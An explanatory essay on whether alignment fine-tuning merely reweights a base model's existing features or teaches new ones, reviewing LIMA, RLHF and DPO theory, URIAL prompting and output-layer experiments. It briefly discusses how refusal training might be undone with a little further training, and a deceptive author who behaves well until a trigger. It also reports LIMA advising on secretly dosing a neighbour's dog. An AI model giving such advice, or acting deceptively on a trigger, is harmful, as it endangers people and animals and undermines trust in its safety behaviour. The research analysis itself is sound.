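# Does alignment fine-tuning reweight what a language model already has, or teach it new features?

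## What does it mean to call alignment fine-tuning shallow?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. In *alignment fine-tuning*, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, match human preferences and refuse harmful requests. *Safety training* is the part of alignment fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful outputs.

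Researchers disagree about whether alignment fine-tuning only selects among abilities and behaviours the base model already has, or changes what the model represents and computes. The answer matters for safety because a habit of refusing, added to an otherwise unchanged base model, might be as easy to remove as it was to add. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers have used "shallow" and "superficial" to mean several different things.

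### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, and an answer to a question is only one possible continuation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, answers in two sentences that give Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Cases like this make the "selection" view attractive, because both models give the right name and their answers differ mostly in form.

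The standard recipe for getting from one to the other comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their starting point was that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Human labellers write good responses to prompts, and the model trains to imitate them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts.
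2. Reward modelling. Labellers rank several of the model's responses to a prompt, and a second network learns to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. This took about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

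Training a model this way to score well on a learned reward is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions better, so the prompt recovered only part of the gain.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

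### What a feature is

Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which every layer modifies in turn. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in those activations and uses to compute its output. For example, a feature might be that a passage is in French or that a request is dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires evidence of both representation and use. A feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept, and turning the feature up or down must change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

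The simplest working picture treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. In the notation of *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), with the layer labels left out, the activations $h(x)$ for an input $x$ are roughly a sum

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. Fine-tuning can then do two quite different things. It can leave the directions alone and change how strongly later layers respond to them, so that a "dangerous request" direction which used to have little effect on the next token now pushes hard towards a refusal. That is *feature reweighting*. Or it can add a term to the sum, a direction for some pattern that the base model did not encode at all.

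Treating features as single directions is an approximation. Barez and colleagues list evidence that some concepts do not fit single directions, and they warn that finding one direction that controls refusal does not show that the model represents refusal only there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also finds that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, for directions and for nodes in a circuit. The claim that fine-tuning created no new features therefore always depends on how one looks for them.

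### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The debate got its name from the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and learns from alignment "which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversation with people. On this hypothesis, a base model can already write the forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries, spam and patient explanations found on the web, and alignment trains it to stick to the explanations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model "sufficiently". To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples.

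An early critical post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argued that the hypothesis is vague and that only the corollary is concrete enough to refute. Even the corollary is imprecise, because it doesn't define "sufficiently", so it is unclear whether a model that responds safely 80% of the time is sufficiently tuned. The post also argued that the corollary is false. Some text on the web comes from dishonest and malicious people, and a small set of well-behaved examples is consistent with a deceptive author who behaves well until some trigger arrives. The examples therefore give a text-predicting model little basis for ruling out such an author. One reply was that the hypothesis was never meant as a guarantee of good behaviour. That seems right, since a claim about where abilities come from can be true even if the resulting assistant is untrustworthy.

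Lambert accepts an idea related to the superficial alignment hypothesis, that fine-tuning draws out potential already in the base model. In one example, new fine-tuning on a largely unchanged base raised a small open model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48. Lambert expects even this view to hold only for light fine-tuning as the share of computing power spent after pretraining grows. But Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis itself wrong. Base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. This is a good objection if the hypothesis is meant to cover all training after pretraining. It is less relevant to whether learning to be polite, or to refuse, goes deep, because rewarding correct mathematics trains a different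 behaviour.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis still had no precise definition three years after LIMA. They observed that its supporters had argued from different facts: that adaptation takes little data, that it takes few parameters, or that a careful prompt can do the job with no training. To make the hypothesis precise, they measure the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.

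### Five senses of "shallow"

At least five claims go under the one word.

- Little data is needed. A few thousand examples, against the trillions of tokens of pretraining, turn a base model into an assistant.
- Few parameters change. It is enough to train a small fraction of the weights, or to restrict the update to a few directions, as the method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does.
- Only output probabilities shift. The fine-tuned model gives responses the base model could already have given, with different frequencies. This is *output reweighting*.
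- Internal features stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes how strongly existing features affect the output and creates no new ones.
- The result is easily undone. A little more training, or a clever prompt, brings the old behaviour back.

The same fine-tuning run can look small when measured by its training data and large when measured by the change in the model's parameters. Researchers have compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter with little loss of performance, and have taken this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that for a model with 3 billion parameters this still comes to $3 \times 10^9$ bits, while the largest fine-tuning dataset they compared it with takes up about $3 \times 10^7$ bits. Given the base model and the training procedure, the data determine the update, so the compressed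 update takes up about a hundred times as many bits as the data needed to reproduce it.

A small update need not leave a model's features fixed. If training touches only the network's last linear layer, the features beneath it cannot change. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of training does poorly on grade-school mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got the same result with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, although other methods adapted the same model to the task well with short programs. A modest amount of information was therefore enough, but not when it could act only at the output. These results don't establish that the successful methods taught the model new features, because freezing everything below the last layer also prevents training from rerouting old features between earlier layers, which would count as reweighting. The results also come from mathematics and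 may not carry over to refusal.

Prompting is the limiting case of changing few parameters, because it changes none. The abstract of *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports strong performance from examples placed in the prompt, without SFT or RLHF. The prompt still alters the activations at every later token, so the features that are active can change greatly while the model's set of available features stays the same.

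Good outputs also don't show what a model has learned. In small-scale experiments, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models that saw the same amount of misaligned pretraining data on different schedules. One schedule raised the misaligned share from 5% to 80%, and the other kept it at 40%. The models were then fine-tuned on purely aligned samples, and their loss fell in much the same way. But targeted tests showed that their alignment was not equally robust, and that models that seemed well behaved could still have failed to learn the underlying rule.

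Ease of undoing is the least reliable of the five as a guide to the others. Fine-tuning could build an elaborate new detector of dangerous requests but link it to refusal through one weak connection. A few steps of further training could then cut that connection and restore full compliance while leaving the detector intact. Fine-tuning could also build no new features and instead tie an old one to refusal so strongly that undoing the tie takes a long time.

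### What RLHF does to the probabilities

For RLHF, the claim that only output probabilities shift has an exact mathematical form. Fix a prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of response $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that response. A model trained only to maximise average reward would do best by putting all its probability on the single top-scoring response, a failure that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, times a constant $\beta$:

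$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

Putting the two sums together gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} .$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

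Training cannot affect $\beta \log Z$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is exactly $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

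$Z$ cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of two kinds of response, so the new odds between them are the old odds times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward. Suppose a base model refuses a certain dangerous request 2% of the time, every refusal earns a reward 1 higher than every other response, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The old odds of refusal are 1 to 49. The multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the new odds are about 450 to 1 and the model refuses 99.8% of the time.

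The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues tried the four values below in one experiment. The rest of the table shows what the formula gives for the same imaginary request.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Refusal rate (from 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | 99.99999% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the model goes from almost always complying to almost never complying. Someone could reasonably call this change shallow, because the relative frequencies within the refusals and within the compliant answers stay the same. A refusal that was twice as common as another in the base model is still twice as common. The same is true of the compliant answers, though each now appears at a tiny fraction of its old frequency.

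DPO aims at the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. In the usual model of human preferences, the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The awkward term $\beta \log Z$ then drops out, and what remains is a loss that needs nothing but the two models' probabilities for the better response $y_w$ and the worse one $y_l$:

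$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

In practice, $\pi_0$ is usually the model after SFT, not the base model, though the worked example skips SFT. Strictly, the formula relates the final model to the SFT model and does not describe what SFT did.

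### Why the formula does not settle the matter

However, any distribution $\pi$ with the same *support* as the base model $\pi_0$ fits this formula, so it is a reweighting of the base model for some reward. Two distributions have the same support if they give non-zero probability to the same responses. If the reward is $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, then $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals $\pi(y)$, and $\pi$ is the optimum of RLHF.

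The condition on support excludes almost nothing. The final step of a standard language model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never gives exactly zero, so every token, and therefore every string, has a nonzero probability. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights. By the formula's standard, a finished base model is just a reweighting of that random network, even though nobody thinks pretraining is shallow.

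Reweighting can also make extremely unlikely responses common. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward advantage of about 2.8 raises a response from one chance in a trillion to even odds. Formally, this is output reweighting, but "a response the base model could already produce" loses most of its ordinary meaning when nobody would ever see the base model produce it.

Training may not reach the optimum either. Korbak and colleagues note that a network of a given design may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, in which case training can at best find a distribution near it. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of the better response as well as the worse one, though by less, and that the lost probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the training data.

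The deeper gap is that $\pi^*$ describes outputs, and a network has to compute them. The model writes one token at a time, before the response exists and before anything can score it. To follow $\pi^*$, it must multiply the old probability of each next token by

$$\frac{V(\text{text so far plus this token})}{V(\text{text so far})},$$

where $V$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the starting model might go on from that point. Something inside the network has to estimate this ratio. If the reward favours refusing dangerous requests, the network must work out whether a request is dangerous. Perhaps the base model already has a feature for that, and fine-tuning only has to connect it to the first words of a refusal. Perhaps it has none, or a crude one, and fine-tuning has to build it.

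A simple change in a model's outputs may require the network to compute something new. In an artificial example, the reward favours refusal when the prompt contains an odd number of letters and compliance otherwise. For any single prompt, fine-tuning just multiplies the odds between two familiar kinds of response by a constant, as in the worked example. But the network now has to track whether the number of letters is odd or even, which a base model would have had little reason to represent.

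The computation can also happen outside the network. Korbak and colleagues observe that one can approximate the same target by drawing responses from the unchanged base model and discarding those that score badly. In the worked example, keeping every refusal and one in 22,000 of the other responses reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly and takes about 50 draws for each response kept. The base model's features stay the same because its weights never change, and the reward model does all the new computation. A fine-tuned network with the same output probabilities must do that computation itself, and its outputs alone do not show whether it uses features it inherited or features it had to learn.

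## How little does it take to turn a base model into an assistant?

The early argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis was that if a thousand examples can turn a base model into a good assistant, the base model must already have had most of what the assistant needs. Researchers then found ways to do it with even less data, down to three examples in a prompt. Meanwhile, developers expanded *post-training*, the usual name for all training after pretraining. It now covers mathematics and programming as well as alignment fine-tuning, and can use billions of tokens.

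### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues took 750 of LIMA's 1,000 examples from websites: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote 200 more themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but every answer had to sound like a helpful assistant, so they threw out Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. The set contains about 750,000 tokens.

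Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or had no preference in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, and 43% against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

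Two smaller experiments support the idea that the examples drew out abilities the base model already had. With a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers, while filtering the examples for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. And when Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single exchanges, the share of excellent replies in ten test chats rose from 45% to 76%, even though 30 conversations are far too few to teach a network to converse from scratch.

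There was less evidence on safety. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It recommended an antihistamine to a user who asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog that would "look natural".

### How many tokens change

LIMA's results are only indirect evidence of what fine-tuning changes. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared base and aligned models token by token. They had the aligned model write a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen.

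Across 1,000 prompts, the top-ranked token from the base Llama 2 7B matched the chat model's choice 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", along with words that begin refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual content mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The models differed most near the start of a response and less as it went on.

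Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it is good evidence that the facts in the answers came from pretraining. But the base model always had the aligned model's preceding text as context, so the test shows that it can continue an assistant's answer, which is easier than starting one. Small disagreements also add up. If two models had a 77.7% chance of agreeing on each token, independent of the other tokens, they would write the same first 20 tokens less than 1% of the time. Counting tokens also gives "sorry" the same weight as any other word, even though it can determine whether a user gets instructions for making a weapon.

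Later work on reasoning models shows how much a few tokens can matter. These models learned by reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward for correct answers, so they are a comparison case, not examples of alignment fine-tuning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model, which solved about 8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, with one RL-trained version, which solved about 25%. The team let the base model write the solutions, but let the RL-trained model pick the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed sharply. Changing about 38 tokens per response, or 4% of the total, was enough to match the RL-trained model's accuracy. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the RL-trained model's responses brought accuracy down to 8%.

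Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found the same pattern in four pairs of smaller models. RL changed the model's first choice of token at 1% to 4% of positions, and the new first choice was nearly always one of the base model's top five. Substituting random plausible tokens at those positions did not help.

In both experiments the RL-trained model chose the replacements, so the results show that its advantage lies in a few choices per answer, but not how hard those choices are to make. Akgül and colleagues partly addressed that question by sampling a few hundred solutions from the base model and training it, only at positions where it was uncertain, to favour the tokens that had led to correct answers. With tens of problems and minutes on a single GPU, this matched or beat full RL on mathematics tests. The method leaves out every problem that the base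 model never solves, so it shows that making a model reliable can take little data and compute, but it doesn't test whether the same is true of teaching a model to solve problems it never could.

The number of tokens that change also depends on the kind of training. The Qwen team found that SFT on the same base model shifted probabilities at many more positions than RL did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar contrast after training on mathematics. RL mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT shifted many kinds of token, including some irrelevant to the task. SFT is usually the first step of alignment fine-tuning, so alignment fine-tuning may change more tokens than RL on reasoning problems does.

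### An assistant from a prompt

If the base model already has what it needs, a prompt might be enough. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's question. The text contains general instructions and three example exchanges in the style of a polished assistant. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

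The researchers had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score the responses to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B got 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after RLHF. Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with URIAL (4.33) than after RLHF (4.47). Its safety score rose from 1.57 with a bare template to 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight, almost equal to the RLHF version's 5.00. Lin and colleagues said that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning.

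Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt with more base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a standard test in which a judge model scores answers out of 10. Each question has a follow-up, or second turn.

| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: fine-tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: fine-tuned |
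|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the fine-tuned version on the first turn only for the first two models in the table, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested themselves. With the stronger and newer models it fell at least a point behind, and it did far worse on follow-up questions. Part of the second-turn gap arises because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Rewriting them as two-turn conversations raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned model's 7.73.

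Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings, which always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. This makes the prompt less impressive, but it also suggests that the base model could already follow instructions fairly well. Fine-tuned models did well under all the sampling settings, so one effect of fine-tuning is to make good answers more reliable.

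Adding more examples to the prompt raised scores, which levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. With the same good examples, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on the first turn, but fine-tuning did clearly better on the second. Both the content and the style of the examples mattered. When the researchers paired each question in a set of six examples with another question's answer, Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

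### Retraining only the output layer

A prompt can change the activations in every layer, so URIAL's success says little about where in the network the assistant's behaviour comes from. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, ran an experiment that does. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything else in a Llama 2 base model and learned a correction $\Delta W$, so that the scores became

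$$(W + \Delta W)\,h .$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to minimize the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of Llama 2 Chat. The corrected model uses only the base model's features. They called the part of alignment that this correction captures "superficial knowledge".

| Test | Size | Base | New output layer | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
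| | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA, factual accuracy | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new output layer matched full alignment on the toxicity and safety tests. Across the two model sizes, it recovered 78% of full alignment's improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% of its improvement on GSM8K.

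On one GSM8K problem, a correction at the output layer gave the base model Llama 2 Chat's step-by-step layout but not its accurate addition. A customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, and the task is to find the total cost. The base model added up the prices of one dozen of each. The corrected model worked in steps and got all three subtotals right, but then wrote that 204 + 160 + 330 = 894. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct total, 694.

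The safety result is the strongest evidence so far that refusal can work by feature reweighting, since the layers below the output never changed. But the safety test contains only harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score. The corrected model did answer many mathematics problems, so the base model's final activations must at least distinguish those problems from dangerous requests. That distinction is easy, and the test provides little evidence about harder cases, such as a harmless question that sounds alarming. The result also doesn't show that Llama 2 Chat produces safe answers the same way. Meta trained all of that model's layers, and the training may have created new features that the test doesn't require.

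Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 2 base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples. This made them more harmful, with the 7B model's harm score rising from 3.84 to 4.63, probably because nearly all of LIMA's examples show an assistant doing what the user asks. A small dataset was enough to make a model helpful, but it also left the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Anyone making a claim about how little data alignment needs should therefore specify which part of alignment they mean.

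### What more data adds

LIMA's test prompts were mostly open-ended, and people judged the answers by preference. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with answers that a program can check, among them mathematics, programming and questions that need several steps of reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on datasets of increasing size, from 100 examples up to 10,000 where a task had that many. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

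$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies performance by the same factor, so there is no point at which a small set has done the job.

They then asked GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors barely fell after the first 100 training examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size, which for mathematics was 7,500 examples.

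Another of their experiments casts doubt on how Zhou and colleagues measured success. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time, because the LIMA copy's pleasant manner hid its lower accuracy. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model. Zhou and colleagues mostly relied on human judges and open-ended prompts, so this problem may affect their results less, but a preference test can still miss what a model has failed to learn.

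Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results refute the idea that a small set of examples is enough for every task, but they don't show that the additional data taught new abilities. A base model that solves a problem once in twenty attempts could improve steadily as training makes the successful approach more common, which is how Akgül and colleagues explain the gains from RL. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, using news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. Models already trained on multi-step questions learned the new facts and used them better than the base model did. That contradicts a strict reading of the hypothesis, although Zhou and colleagues had only claimed that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

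### The shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the evidence from both sides on one scale. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how often each occurs and a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K the inputs are mathematics problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *task complexity* at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score on average. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the task complexity becomes

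$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then says that for many useful tasks, no short program reaches a high score on its own, but a short program does so with the help of a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short is short enough. They plot the best score they can find at each length.

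No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, so they looked for short programs in three ways:

- A prompting program contains a few compressed examples, which it places before each question.
- A data program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- A parameter program contains a trained change to the weights, usually in the compact form that LoRA produces, and adds it to the model.

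The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus any data it stores, not counting standard software libraries. The researchers compress text using the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and one with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. Examples to which the base model already assigns high probability therefore take very little space to store.

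The tests used three base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompting programs, which need a script of 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was one of these, only about 650 bits were used for the examples. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. Data programs did best at middle lengths. Parameter programs were the longest and reached the highest scores.

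Instruction following, the closest of the three tasks to alignment, required more bits. It was measured with IFEval, which tests whether answers obey rules such as using no commas. Olmo3 7B needed about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best score on IFEval, compared with 5 million for GSM8K. Both amounts are tiny next to the 24 terabytes of text in the model's pretraining.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared random, pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. With random weights, Olmo3 7B scored no higher than 1.1% on GSM8K with any program. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%, but this required a program of 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement. Post-training greatly shortened the program needed for a high score because the weights now held information that the program previously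 had to supply.

SmolLM3 fits this account less well. Before post-training, its best GSM8K score was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits. That is roughly the size of all the model's weights, so the program could hold a complete retrained copy of the model. After post-training, the best score was 82.8%. Either post-training did more than make existing performance easy to reach, or the search missed better programs for the base model.

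Vergara-Browne and colleagues can use the framework to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. How much information a task takes depends on the target score, so a model can need little information to reach one score and much more to go beyond it. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph, and none of their longer programs did much better. They accept that the last few percentage points may need considerably more information. This is a fair reply, but accepting it means giving up LIMA's simple claim that a small set of examples is enough.

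They object that Chen and colleagues have no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when a linear layer can read it out. The objection is right if the question is how much information adaptation adds. But Chen's restriction is useful for testing whether features changed, because it holds the features fixed.

The measure has several limits. Every published length is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist. Nobody can yet estimate the complexity of these tasks without a model, so nobody has measured how much pretraining reduces it. The post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the collapse. None of the tasks was about safety, so the results don't measure how many bits it takes to make a model refuse.

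A task with a short description may also require a complex change inside the network. The odd-letter rule from the earlier artificial example fits into one line of Python, but a network might need a new feature to apply it. Low task complexity is therefore consistent with fine-tuning either reweighting existing features or creating new ones.

### From thousands of examples to billions of tokens

Current post-training uses far more data than LIMA did. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion different tokens, about 50,000 times as many as LIMA, and Olmo3's used 45 billion. Each figure is less than 1% of the tokens used to pretrain that model. But Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, point out that post-training can now reach hundreds of billions of tokens, as many as were used to pretrain leading models such as GPT-3 a few years earlier.

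To test what training on this scale can do without pretraining, they took the designs of four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and set the weights at random. They then ran SFT for about 100 billion tokens on worked solutions to either mathematics or programming problems. They reasoned that these models should fail if post-training only unlocks what pretraining put there. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt for the 7-billion-parameter design.

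| Training | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, strict answer format | 4.2 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Pretraining only, relaxed answer format | 61.8 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| SFT only | 79.5 | 27.1 | 44.4 |
| Brief pretraining, then SFT | 88.0 | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| Full pretraining, then SFT | 93.6 | 47.9 | 58.7 |

The first two rows contain some of the clearest evidence for the superficial view. On MATH-500, grading the base model's answer format more leniently raises its score from 4.2% to 61.8% without any training. On the harder competition problems, the same leniency adds less than five points, so most of the improvement from SFT there came from something other than format.

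The models without pretraining far outperformed the base models on the harder tests and came within 8 to 21 points of the models that had both kinds of training. After pretraining on 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the usual amount, most of the models closed 25% to 84% of the remaining gap. Hassid and colleagues suspect that this short stage mainly teaches the model basic language and gives its weights a better starting point.

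A network with random weights has no mathematical features to reweight, so this training must have built them. The same data may not build the same features in a pretrained network, which may already have suitable ones. But a model's improvement after 100 billion tokens of SFT is no longer evidence that it already had the ability. The result also suggests that the 1.1% Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from a random network may be low partly because their programs had far less data to work with.

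The skills were narrow, and even with full pretraining, models trained only on mathematics did badly at programming, and vice versa. The experiments also left out RL, which cannot start from a random network because such a network would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. Models that weren't pretrained may still have benefited from pretraining indirectly, since SFT datasets often consist of solutions written by other, pretrained models.

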